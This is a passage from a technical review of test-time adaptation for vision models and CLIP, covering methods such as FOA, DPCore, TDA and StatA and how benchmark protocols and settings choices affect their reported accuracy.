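Correlated batches skew batch statistics and bias the loss. Layer normalisation avoids the first problem because it uses no batch statistics, but the loss is still biased. Many methods for transformers also reintroduce batch averages in another form, such as a loss that matches feature statistics.

The network's starting accuracy also matters. The transformer that Tent harmed on the stream of mixed ImageNet-C corruptions had only 30% accuracy before adaptation. In a similar test in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), Tent raised a transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 56.9%. But when Tent adapted the same transformer to fog alone, with the images shuffled, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3%.

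### Searching for a prompt without gradients

Niu and colleagues propose forward-optimisation adaptation (FOA) for devices that can run a network but not train it. Gradient steps need backpropagation, a backward pass through the network that uses a lot of memory. Many small devices don't support backpropagation, and some chips have the network's weights built in.

FOA leaves the weights alone and changes an added input, called a prompt. A vision transformer turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch, plus a class token that gathers information for the final prediction. FOA inserts three more vectors into this sequence, 2,304 numbers in all for the network in the tests. It searches for good values with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES:

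1. For each batch, FOA draws 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
2. It runs the whole batch through the network once with each candidate and computes a fitness value, where lower is better.
3. It outputs the predictions of the best candidate.
4. It moves and reshapes the normal distribution to favour prompts like the ones that ranked highest.

The fitness function is

$$\sum_{x}H(\hat y(x))+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert\mu_i-\mu_i^S\rVert+\lVert\sigma_i-\sigma_i^S\rVert\right),$$

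where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the class token after layer $i$, computed over the batch. The superscript $S$ marks the same statistics on source images, for which 32 unlabelled images are enough. With entropy alone as the fitness, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 44.9%, well below the unadapted 55.5%. The statistics alone gave 63.4%, and both terms together gave 65.4%.

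FOA also shifts each image's final features by the difference between the source mean and a running average of the test means. This raised accuracy to 66.3%. The table compares accuracy and resource use for 50,000 images.

| | Accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 119 s | 819 MB |
| Shift of the final features only | 59.1% | 120 s | 821 MB |
| Tent | 59.6% | 259 s | 5,165 MB |
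| SAR | 62.7% | 517 s | 5,166 MB |
| FOA, 2 candidates | 59.6% | 255 s | 830 MB |
| FOA, 6 candidates | 62.7% | 740 s | 830 MB |
| FOA, 28 candidates | 66.3% | 3,386 s | 832 MB |

FOA saves memory but not time. With 28 candidates, it processed about 15 images per second on a desktop graphics card, half the rate of a camera recording 30 frames per second. With six candidates, it processed 68 images per second and was as accurate as SAR. FOA also works on networks that store their weights at low precision, where gradient methods have trouble, and it raised the accuracy of an 8-bit version from 54.1% to 63.5%.

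The choice of loss seems to matter more than how FOA minimises it. Minimising the same loss with ordinary gradient descent on the normalisation layers gave 70.5% accuracy, so a device that can run backpropagation does better with it. *FOZO* (2026) keeps the forward-only approach but argues that CMA-ES converges too slowly on a test stream. It estimates a gradient from two forward passes per batch, one with the prompt shifted slightly in a random direction and one with it shifted the same distance in the opposite direction.

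Both the statistics term and the final shift assume that the test images have a typical mix of classes. The running average in the shift has a rate of 0.1, so it moves halfway to a new mean in about seven batches, or 15 seconds of video. If the single channel in the earlier example were the final feature, seven batches of only A images would move the boundary from 3 to 3.5, and the network would label 17% of the A images as B.

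On a correlated stream, where classes arrived in order, FOA's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.1%, while Tent's rose slightly, from 59.6% to 60.2%. FOA was still the best method in that test and well above the unadapted network, but its lead over Tent shrank from 6.7 points to 1.9. FOA uses batch statistics on this network and Tent doesn't, which would explain the difference, although the researchers didn't test the two parts of FOA separately on this stream.

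### A set of prompts for changing domains

A single prompt has to be relearned whenever the weather changes. Zhang, Mehra and colleagues (2024), in *DPCore*, keep a growing set of prompts instead, so that the network can reuse an old one when fog returns. Each prompt consists of eight vectors, and DPCore learns it by gradient descent on the distance

$$d(\Gamma^S,\Gamma_t(p))=\lVert\mu^S-\mu_t(p)\rVert+\lVert\sigma^S-\sigma_t(p)\rVert .$$

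Here $\Gamma_t(p)$ denotes the mean and standard deviation of the final features of batch $t$ with prompt $p$, and $\Gamma^S$ denotes those of 300 unlabelled source images. DPCore stores each prompt $p_j$ with statistics $\Gamma_j$ of the batches the prompt came from, computed without any prompt, but it stores no images.

When a new batch arrives, DPCore first runs it without a prompt to get $\Gamma_t$. It then combines the stored prompts into one, with weights

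$$w_j=\frac{\exp(-d(\Gamma_t,\Gamma_j)/\tau)}{\sum_l\exp(-d(\Gamma_t,\Gamma_l)/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest prompt dominates. A second run with the combined prompt $p_w$ shows how far it brings the batch towards the source:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{d(\Gamma^S,\Gamma_t(p_w))}{d(\Gamma^S,\Gamma_t)} .$$

If the ratio is above 0.8, the stored prompts don't help enough, so DPCore learns a new prompt from scratch. Otherwise, it refines the combined prompt with one gradient step and moves the stored prompts and statistics towards the result, each in proportion to its weight.

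For example, suppose the set contains one prompt for noise and one for fog, at distances of 1 and 3 from the new batch. With $\tau=1$, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the batch's distance from the source is 10 without a prompt and 6 with the combined prompt, the ratio is 0.6 and DPCore reuses the existing prompts. If the combined prompt only reduces the distance to 9, the ratio is 0.9 and DPCore adds a third prompt.

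Reusing prompts makes sense because they transfer between similar conditions. A prompt learned on Gaussian noise gave 40.4% error on shot noise, close to the 39.9% from a prompt learned on shot noise. But on low-contrast images, the Gaussian prompt raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%.

Zhang and colleagues tested DPCore on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, first with the usual long domains and then with domains that return at irregular intervals and are often brief. ViDA, the strongest earlier method in the second test, adds about seven million parameters to the network and first trains them on labelled source data. The table gives average errors.

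| | Long domains | Irregular domains |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Tent | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| ViDA | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| DPCore | 39.9% | 42.1% |

When domains changed quickly, ViDA lost most of its advantage over the source model, and Tent lost all of its own. DPCore lost about two points, and its set of prompts grew from 14 to 25. Limiting DPCore to one prompt for the whole stream of long domains gave an error of 50.8%, and learning a new prompt for every batch gave 48.3%. Full DPCore did better than both by sharing prompts mainly among similar batches. It took 1.8 times as long as Tent, whereas learning a new prompt for every batch took 11 times as long.

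DPCore also improved segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The test used real driving photographs taken in bad conditions and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The source model scored 56.7%. DPCore scored 62.5% when the conditions followed a regular cycle and 61.0% when they changed irregularly, compared with 61.9% and 59.2% for ViDA. The gains were smaller than on ImageNet-C, where the corruptions are synthetic.

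DPCore assumes that each batch comes from one domain, and it needs enough images to estimate a mean. With one image per batch, every method in the comparison did worse than the source model. Collecting 64 images in a buffer before each update brought DPCore's error back to 41.2%. These experiments vary the order of the domains but not the order of the classes. A run of images from one class, such as cars in a traffic jam, also shifts the batch mean, so DPCore could mistake it for a new domain and learn a prompt for it.

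### Caches for CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on images and captions from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a car" and picking the most similar. Every class therefore has a reference point before any image of that class arrives, and the test stream can't move it.

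Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an early method for adapting CLIP, adjusts the text prompt for each image. It makes many altered copies of the image, keeps the confident predictions, minimises the entropy of their average, and resets the prompt before the next image. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) distinguishes this episodic adaptation from online adaptation, which also uses earlier batches. The order of the stream can't affect an episodic method, because it keeps nothing from earlier images.

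Tuning a prompt for every image is slow. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its training-free dynamic adapter (TDA) cut the time for ImageNet from over 12 hours to 16 minutes. TDA uses no gradients and keeps two caches of image features, with a short queue for each class.

The positive cache holds confident predictions. Each entry pairs an image's feature vector with its pseudo-label, and when a class's queue is full, a new image replaces the stored image with the highest entropy if its own entropy is lower. The negative cache holds images with moderately uncertain predictions and marks the classes that CLIP considered plausible for them. The final scores for an image with feature vector $f$ are

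$$f\,W^{\top}+A(f\,Q_p^{\top})\,L_p-A(f\,Q_n^{\top})\,L_n,\qquad A(z)=\alpha\,e^{-\beta(1-z)} .$$

$W$ contains the text vectors, $Q_p$ and $Q_n$ the stored features, and $L_p$ and $L_n$ their labels. In this formula $\alpha$ is a weight, not an averaging rate, and $\beta$ sets how quickly influence fades as similarity drops. (The equations of Karmanov and colleagues contain two minus signs that would cancel. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the negative cache as a plain subtraction, as here.)

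With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=5$, a stored image with a similarity of 0.9 adds 1.21 to the score of its class, and one with a similarity of 0.5 adds only 0.16. If CLIP scores pedestrian 1 point higher than car, the probability of a car is 27%. Two stored images of cars at 0.9 and one of a pedestrian at 0.5 raise that probability to 78%.

If the stream has contained only cars, the queues for other classes are empty. When the first pedestrian appears, the cache adds nothing to the score for pedestrian, while three stored cars with a similarity of 0.7 add 1.34 points to the score for car, enough to overturn CLIP's correct answer. The queue length limits the damage by capping what the cache can add to any class, at 6 points for three stored images. TDA also takes its pseudo-labels from CLIP's own predictions, not the corrected ones, so the pedestrian can still enter the right queue. A wrong correction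 therefore doesn't lead to more wrong labels, whereas a bad weight update would.

Searching a cache takes time too. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* reports that TDA runs at half of CLIP's speed on ImageNet. The paper's own method replaces the cache with one running prototype per class. It reportedly averages 69.4% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 68.0% for TDA and 65.6% for unadapted CLIP, and runs at 92% of CLIP's speed.

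### Varying the number of classes

Several other methods for CLIP cluster the images in each batch, assigning them all to classes jointly. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues showed how much these methods depend on the number of classes in a batch. They used 11 datasets, including ImageNet, satellite images, food, pets and frames of human actions, and averaged the accuracy over 1,000 batches for each setting.

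| Batch size | Classes present | CLIP | EM-Dirichlet | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1–4 | 65.2% | 68.5% | 38.9% | 70.4% |
| 64 | 5–25 | 65.2% | 67.5% | 42.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 65.2% | 64.4% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 65.2% | 33.6% | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| Whole dataset | All | 65.2% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 69.9% |

TransCLIP models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution. Its objective favours clusters of equal size, so when few classes are present, it assigns some of their images to absent classes. EM-Dirichlet penalises the number of classes it uses, which helps in small batches but makes its results much worse when many classes are present. Either method would show a clear gain over CLIP if tested only in the setting that suits it.

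StatA, the method that Zanella and colleagues propose, also fits Gaussian clouds but ties each one to the text vector of its class. If a batch contains $n_k$ images that StatA currently assigns to class $k$, with an average feature vector $v_k$, the centre of the class becomes

$$\mu_k=\beta_k v_k+(1-\beta_k)\,t_k,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+\alpha},$$

where $t_k$ is the text vector and $\alpha=1$ in all the main experiments. With no images the centre stays at the text vector, with one image it moves halfway to that image, and with nine it moves 90% of the way. StatA treats the variances similarly. It then reassigns the images, using the fitted clouds, CLIP's original predictions and a term like the one in LAME that rewards similar images for sharing a class, and repeats both steps until they settle.

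StatA counts only the most likely class of each image so that small probabilities don't shift the centres of absent classes. In a batch of 1,000 images, a probability of 0.1% from each would add up to one whole image and pull the centre of an absent class halfway towards the average of the batch.

The group also tested streams of 128-image batches with increasingly correlated classes and averaged the results over 100 streams per setting. MTA is an episodic method that combines altered copies of a single image.

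| Dirichlet concentration | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | One class after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| MTA | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Tent | 65.8% | 65.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| TDA | 67.7% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| StatA | 67.0% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 69.1% |

No method's average accuracy collapsed, unlike that of the convolutional networks in earlier tests. TDA's average gain over CLIP fell from 2.5 points to 1.4 as correlation rose, and at the highest correlation TDA was no better than MTA, which does not use the stream. Much of TDA's gain came from the satellite images, where the gain fell from 12.3 points to 7.0. On the other ten datasets, the average gain fell from 1.5 points to 0.8.

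The averages also don't show Tent's failure on the satellite images, which have only ten classes. Tent gained 3.5 points on the least correlated stream but lost 11.3 when the classes came one after another. StatA benefits from correlation because a batch with few classes contains more images of each, which makes the centres easier to estimate. On ImageNet, however, StatA was 0.4 points worse than CLIP at a concentration of 0.1 and 5.3 points better at 0.001.

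### Benchmarks from 2026

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares more than 20 methods in one codebase. Like the StatA experiments, it uses CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. CLIP dates from 2021, so the results may not carry over to newer vision-language models. The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods. The natural shifts are four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, unusually hard photographs, artistic renditions and sketches.

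| | What changes | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | Text prompt, for each image | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| TPS | Text vectors | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| BATCLIP | Network parameters | 57.5% | 30.9% |
| TDA | Cache | 58.5% | 27.9% |
| BCA | Estimated class features and frequencies | 57.6% | 3.9% |
| ZERO | Nothing, votes over altered copies | 60.9% | 23.0% |

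TPS gained the most on natural shifts (5.8 points) and BATCLIP the most on corruptions (5.4 points), though BATCLIP still classified fewer than a third of the corrupted images correctly. BCA keeps its encoders frozen but fell far below CLIP on corruptions, perhaps because it estimates class frequencies from predictions that are mostly wrong on those images.

ZERO does better than TPT on natural shifts without tuning anything, which suggests that much of the benefit of prompt tuning comes from the altered copies of each image. In a separate experiment that supports this, raising TPT's gradient steps per image from 1 to 20 increased accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times the computation, while using more altered copies with a single step added 3.8 points.

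The benchmark also adds temporal correlation between classes to its datasets. No type of method was best for every kind of shift. Methods that keep updating parameters from one image to the next collapsed unless they were stabilised, for example by periodic resets. CLIP's broad training has therefore not removed the need for the safeguards developed for smaller networks.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns image classification, and Maharana and colleagues say that most work on continual adaptation does too. *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) extends continual adaptation to segmentation with classes named in text.

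Tests of CLIP also tend to study correlation and changing conditions separately. The StatA streams change the mix of classes but leave each dataset's image conditions unchanged. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts CLIP's layer normalisation, treats each corruption as a separate stream. Neither design would show how well a cache works when fog arrives during a long run of cars. TDA's replacement rule is based only on entropy, not age, so confident images from clear weather could stay in the cache long after the fog sets in, much as they can in RoTTA's memory.

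## How results are scored and what comparisons find

Most papers on test-time adaptation report the mean error over the stream. The network classifies each batch as it arrives, with no second attempt, and the researchers then compare the predictions $\hat y_i$ for all $N$ images with the true labels $y_i$:

$$\text{mean error}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\neq y_i].$$

Methods that learn quickly score better, because early mistakes count as much as later ones. But the order of the mistakes doesn't affect the score, so a method that starts well and then collapses can score the same as one that starts badly and improves.

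### What a mean can hide

Suppose a stream has ten windows of equal length, and two methods have these errors:

| | Each of windows 1–8 | Window 9 | Window 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Method A | 15% | 60% | 90% | 27% |
| Method B | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Method A has the lower mean error, although it misclassifies nine out of ten images by the end. If the stream ran for another ten windows and both error rates held steady, A's mean would rise to 58.5% and B's would stay at 28%, so the ranking depends on when the researchers stopped the test.

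A plot of error by time window shows the collapse, but short windows give noisy estimates. With 64 independent images and a true error of 20%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 images it falls to 1.3 points, but that many images make up 33 seconds of video, and a window that long blurs a recovery that takes five batches. Averaging short windows over several runs, each with the images in a different order, avoids this trade-off.

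The windows also show how often a method does worse than the source model, which is 20% of the time for A and never for B. This matters to an operator deciding whether to switch adaptation on at all. But this measure counts small and large losses equally, so the size of the losses has to be reported with it.

In practice, recovery time is the number of batches between a known shift and the point where the error settles. A network can settle quickly at a high error, so a short recovery time means little unless that error is also known. When the shift is gradual, there is no obvious moment to start counting.

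Results also vary with the order of the domains. Fifteen corruptions have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so researchers can only sample them. A sample of ten random orders has a 65% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth. Papers that test several orders usually report the average result, though the worst result is a better indicator of risk.

### Settings chosen with test labels

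Methods that update the network have a learning rate, and many also have thresholds or averaging rates. Researchers who try several values for these settings and report the best result are using the test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten methods, selected settings this way, so its scores show each method's best case.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much the choice matters. They ran seven methods on five datasets. For most methods they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, with eight more for SAR and EATA, which have extra thresholds. They then picked one run by rules an operator could follow. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with ten images per batch. The source model scored 18.0%.

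| | All test labels | 100 test labels | Accuracy on source data | Best settings on CIFAR-100-C | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 36.0% | 32.3% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Tent | 31.4% | 30.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| SAR | 31.3% | 30.9% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| MEMO | 25.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% |

EATA is the most accurate method when the settings are chosen using test labels, but with the settings that worked best on CIFAR-100-C it does worse than no adaptation. The best value for its redundancy threshold depends on the number of classes, which may explain part of the drop. The choice of settings hardly affects MEMO because it resets to the source model after every image, but it is the least accurate method and by far the slowest.

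Choosing the run with the lowest entropy works very badly for the three methods that minimise entropy over the stream, because a collapsed network has very low entropy. Similarly, AdaContrast trains the network to give consistent predictions on altered copies of an image, and choosing its settings by that consistency gave 3.9% accuracy. Cygert and colleagues found that a selection rule usually works better if it measures something the method doesn't already optimise.

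Across all five datasets, choosing settings with a hundred labelled test images usually brought a method within a point of its best accuracy, although on ImageNet-C the gap ranged from 0.4 points for SAR to 3.7 for EATA. A hundred images are too few to distinguish two good settings reliably, because the standard error of a 30% accuracy measured on them is 4.6 points. But they are enough to reject settings that make a method collapse, which probably explains most of the benefit. Accuracy on source data also distinguished collapsed runs from working ones, but it was seldom highest for the best setting, and a company that received only the trained network can't measure it.

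Methods with more settings also gain from luck. If all settings were equally good and measured accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight would look 1.4 points better than average, and the best of 16 would look 1.8 points better.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) had already proposed choosing settings on the held-out corruptions of ImageNet-C and then testing on other datasets. It also reported that well-tuned simple baselines can match sophisticated methods. Boudiaf and colleagues likewise chose settings without using information about the test conditions. This precaution works only if the tuning stream resembles the real one in both length and content. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times, Tent had 60.4% accuracy with settings chosen using test labels and 28.7% with settings chosen on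 another dataset.

### Computing time

Mean error is normally measured on a stream that supplies each batch only after the network has finished processing the previous one. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead tests methods on a stream that runs at a constant speed, just slow enough for the source model to keep up. A method that takes three times as long as the source model adapts on every third batch. The most recently adapted network classifies the two batches in between without adapting to them.

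Tent adapted on one batch in 3, MEMO on one in 54, and DDA, which cleans up each input with an image generator, on one in 810. The next table gives average errors on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for a ResNet-50, with the model reset before each corruption. SHOT is closely related to SHOT-IM, which was included in the earlier tests on object videos.

| | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 82.0% |
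| Batch statistics | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |

EATA stays first because it skips the slow gradient step for many images. SAR drops from second to fourth, and SHOT, which does slightly better with fewer updates, rises to second. DDA and MEMO adapt so rarely that their results are nearly the same as the source model's.

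Running the data stream at constant speed, instead of pausing it while the model adapts, can raise error about as much as tuning lowers it. On four corruptions, raising Tent's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0004 lowered its error from 56.4% to 52.2% when the stream paused, and from 60.8% to 55.9% at constant speed.

RoTTA's error rose much more, from 26.5% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10-C with changing corruptions and correlated classes. That is higher than the source model's 43.5%. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that RoTTA's memory becomes less varied when it misses most of the stream.

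This protocol ties the speed of the stream to the speed of the source model, so a faster network receives a faster stream, whereas a camera's frame rate doesn't depend on the network that processes its images. It also assumes that a spare copy of the network can classify the missed batches without using any extra time or compute. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) removes both assumptions by measuring time in milliseconds and counting a missed batch as a failure.

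On a desktop graphics card, the source model took 39 ms for a batch of 64, Tent 97 ms and SAR 195 ms. The table gives scores on ImageNet-C when a new batch arrived every 39.9 ms. Each score is the share of batches served multiplied by the accuracy on those batches. ETA is EATA without its penalty on weight changes, and CMF is a gradient method from 2024.

| | Batches served | Accuracy on those served | Score |
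|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Batch statistics | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

At this rate SAR could not score more than 20.6% even with perfect predictions. But the rate is extreme. It equals 1,604 images a second, or the output of about 53 cameras at 30 frames a second. A single camera takes 2.1 seconds to fill a batch of 64, so every method in the table could keep up with it on that card. By then the first frame would have waited two seconds for a prediction, a delay that neither protocol counts. Time limits matter most when one computer serves many cameras or the hardware is slow.

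Sreeram and colleagues also scored systems in which a late answer loses value gradually. If the source model takes $\lambda$ milliseconds and adaptation adds a delay $d$, a correct answer is worth

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $T$ is the total response time at which the value has fallen by half. Tent adds about 57 ms. With $T=50$ ms its answers keep 15% of their value, with $T=100$ ms about 51%, and with $T=1{,}000$ ms about 94%.

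Their remaining score is measured under a limit on total adaptation time, after which the network is frozen. With one second per corruption, every gradient method except SHOT-IM fell to 0.1% accuracy after the freeze. SHOT-IM scored 32.2% because it had kept the source model's running statistics. The frozen networks had to replace batch statistics with running statistics, which the other methods had collected too little data to estimate. The failure therefore reflects how the networks were frozen at least as much as what they had learned.

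With unlimited time, CMF had the best accuracy on ten corruptions, but it won 29 of the 240 comparisons across 15 corruptions and 16 time limits. ETA won 103, although it led on no corruption when time was unlimited. The rank correlation between timed and untimed results averaged −0.19 when batches arrived every 39.9 ms and 0.97 when they arrived a quarter as often, so the usual untimed ranking is a good guide if the computer has time to spare. The main tests used shuffled images, a reset before each corruption, default settings and a single random seed.

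### Resets and starting points

Two papers can report results for "Tent on ImageNet-C" that aren't comparable because only one resets the network between corruptions. Papers also use "episodic" differently. In *Tempora* and in the tests of Alfarra and colleagues, it means a reset before each corruption, but in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* it means a reset after every batch. Maharana and colleagues' definition of continual adaptation allows no resets.

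A time limit usually hurts a method by making it skip updates, but it can help when the model is carried forward without a reset, because the method might otherwise learn too much. Alfarra and colleagues ran methods through all the ImageNet-C corruptions without a reset, ending with clean images. When each new batch was held until the method had finished adapting, the errors of Tent and SHOT tended to rise during the run, and these and similar methods often did badly on the clean images. When data arrived at a constant speed, they skipped most of their updates and became competitive with SAR and EATA.

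The source network matters as much as the method. In the earlier tests on ImageNet-C, one vision transformer had 29.9% accuracy before adaptation and another had 55.5%. Alfarra and colleagues measured 56.2% for SAR on a transformer with the lower starting accuracy, so the second network without adaptation is almost as accurate as the first with SAR. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends testing adaptation on the most robust network available. It also reports that updating only the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers works best for convolutional networks, while updating all parameters works best for transformers. A comparison that uses the same choice for both will favour one kind of network.

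Methods also differ in the information they receive. Maharana and colleagues point out that some continual methods, including EATA, use a small amount of source data, although the standard setting forbids it. Cygert and colleagues note that AdaContrast and MEMO alter images with some of the same operations, such as blur, that the benchmarks use as corruptions. This may give the two methods an advantage on ImageNet-C that they would not have in real weather.

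### Grids of many conditions

A benchmark can also vary the stream systematically and test every method on each version. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* also tested shifts other than changes in how images look. No method handled every kind of shift, even with settings chosen using the test labels. This is stronger evidence than a failure with default settings, because poor tuning can't explain the failure.

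*UniTTA* (2024) covers 36 streams that combine different patterns of domains and classes. It generates them with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If each image has a 0.99 probability of keeping the previous image's class, runs of one class last 100 images on average. With ten equally common classes, setting that probability to 0.1 gives an independent, balanced stream. The transition probabilities specify the order more completely than a Dirichlet concentration does.

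The benchmark is meant to help people choose a method for a particular kind of stream. Its creators also propose a method of their own, which adds a normalisation layer balanced across domains and needs no further training. They report that it has the best average result. That average weights all 36 streams equally, however rare each might be in use, so results on streams that resemble an operator's own are more useful for choosing a method.

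### A condition-by-condition test on CIFAR-10-C

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, retested older methods without proposing a new one. They used a standard wide residual network, batches of 200 images, and a fresh copy of the network for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

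| Severity | Source model | Batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% |

The severity 5 results for the source model, batch statistics, and Tent with resets match those that Wang, Fink and colleagues published in 2022. Most of Tent's gain again comes from the batch statistics, and the gradient steps add only about two points.

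Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the ranking of the adaptation methods is uncertain because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. The intervals are wide mainly because the gains vary so much between corruptions. Tent, for example, gained 28 points on noise but only 5 on weather. Comparing the methods within each condition would be more sensitive, and the published averages suggest that Tent was ahead of EATA in nearly every condition.

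Tent did worse than the source model in six of the 75 conditions, and batch statistics did worse in seven. All were mild forms of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. At the lowest severity of brightness, Tent lost 1.14 points and batch statistics 0.79. These losses are small, but if a camera operates mostly in mild conditions, an average over five equally weighted severities would overstate the benefit of adapting.

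EATA's accuracy differed from that of batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute the small difference to EATA's filter for reliable images, but its redundancy filter is a more likely cause. They kept the ImageNet threshold of 0.05, which is so low for ten classes that the redundancy filter would reject almost every image after the first batch. The study is therefore weak evidence about how EATA performs with a suitable threshold.

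The study also varied the batch size for six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The last column shows the number of gradient steps that Tent takes on 10,000 images.

| Images per batch | Source model | Batch statistics | Tent | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68.51% | 82.27% | 83.82% | 313 |
| 128 | 68.51% | 83.35% | 85.06% | 79 |
| 512 | 68.51% | 83.62% | 84.77% | 20 |

Larger batches improved batch statistics in all 12 conditions, but Tent did best with batches of 128 images in seven of them. With 512 images, Tent has better statistics but takes only 20 steps, all at the same learning rate. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this trade-off explains the result, but they did not vary the number of steps separately. The smallest batch they tested, 32 images, is also well above the sizes at which Tent failed in other studies.

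One long test stream has 256 batches at severity 5 and no resets. It runs through six corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, then repeats the first two, Gaussian noise and motion blur. On the second visit, Tent gained 2 points on Gaussian noise, reaching 76.37% accuracy, but only 0.15 points on motion blur, where it reached 86.67%. None of the methods showed a lasting decline.

This is weak evidence of stability, because the stream is short. The paper doesn't state the batch size for this test, but the published percentages are consistent with batches of 64 images, which would make the stream about nine minutes of video. CCC, on which Tent collapsed, is more than 400 times as long. Using batch statistics, which carries nothing over from one batch to the next, gave exactly the same accuracy both times each corruption appeared, so the stream probably repeated the same images. Tent may have improved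 partly because it had already adapted to those images.

The study covers one dataset, one network and one class order. It leaves out CoTTA and SAR, the methods designed for long streams.

### Rankings that carry over to other settings

In tests by Alfarra, Sreeram, and Guha Majumdar and their colleagues, normalising with batch statistics beats the source model on average on shuffled images with severe corruption. The tests use different datasets and networks, but all use batches of at least 32 images. The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of shift. On DomainNet-126, a subset of DomainNet, Cygert and colleagues measured 54.7% accuracy for the source model. Six of the seven methods did worse, even with settings chosen using test labels, while the seventh, AdaContrast, reached 56.5%. Those tests used batches of ten, which may have added to the difficulty.

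EATA keeps its lead over Tent on ImageNet-C under time limits. When Alfarra and colleagues slowed their stream by up to a factor of 16, EATA had the lowest error at every speed. ETA also beat Tent under the strictest version of each of Sreeram and colleagues' three scores, although only barely when both had collapsed. The lead is less reliable when the operator has to choose the settings without labels, as the CIFAR-100-C column of the tuning test shows.

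The ranking of SAR and Tent depends more on the test conditions. On a ResNet-50, SAR did better when the stream waited for the method to finish adapting or ran at an eighth of full speed, and Tent did better at a quarter of full speed or faster. On a vision transformer, SAR still did better at full speed, with 54.5% error compared with Tent's 61.1%. With ten images per batch and settings chosen using test labels, the two were practically equal on the ResNet-50.

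The order in which classes arrive can reverse the ranking of methods. LAME is among the better methods on many correlated streams, but it did worse than the source model in all 240 of Sreeram and colleagues' comparisons on shuffled images. RoTTA's advantage on correlated streams disappeared when the data arrived at constant speed. Of these comparisons, only that test combines correlated classes with a time limit, and it covers a single adaptation method on CIFAR-10-C.
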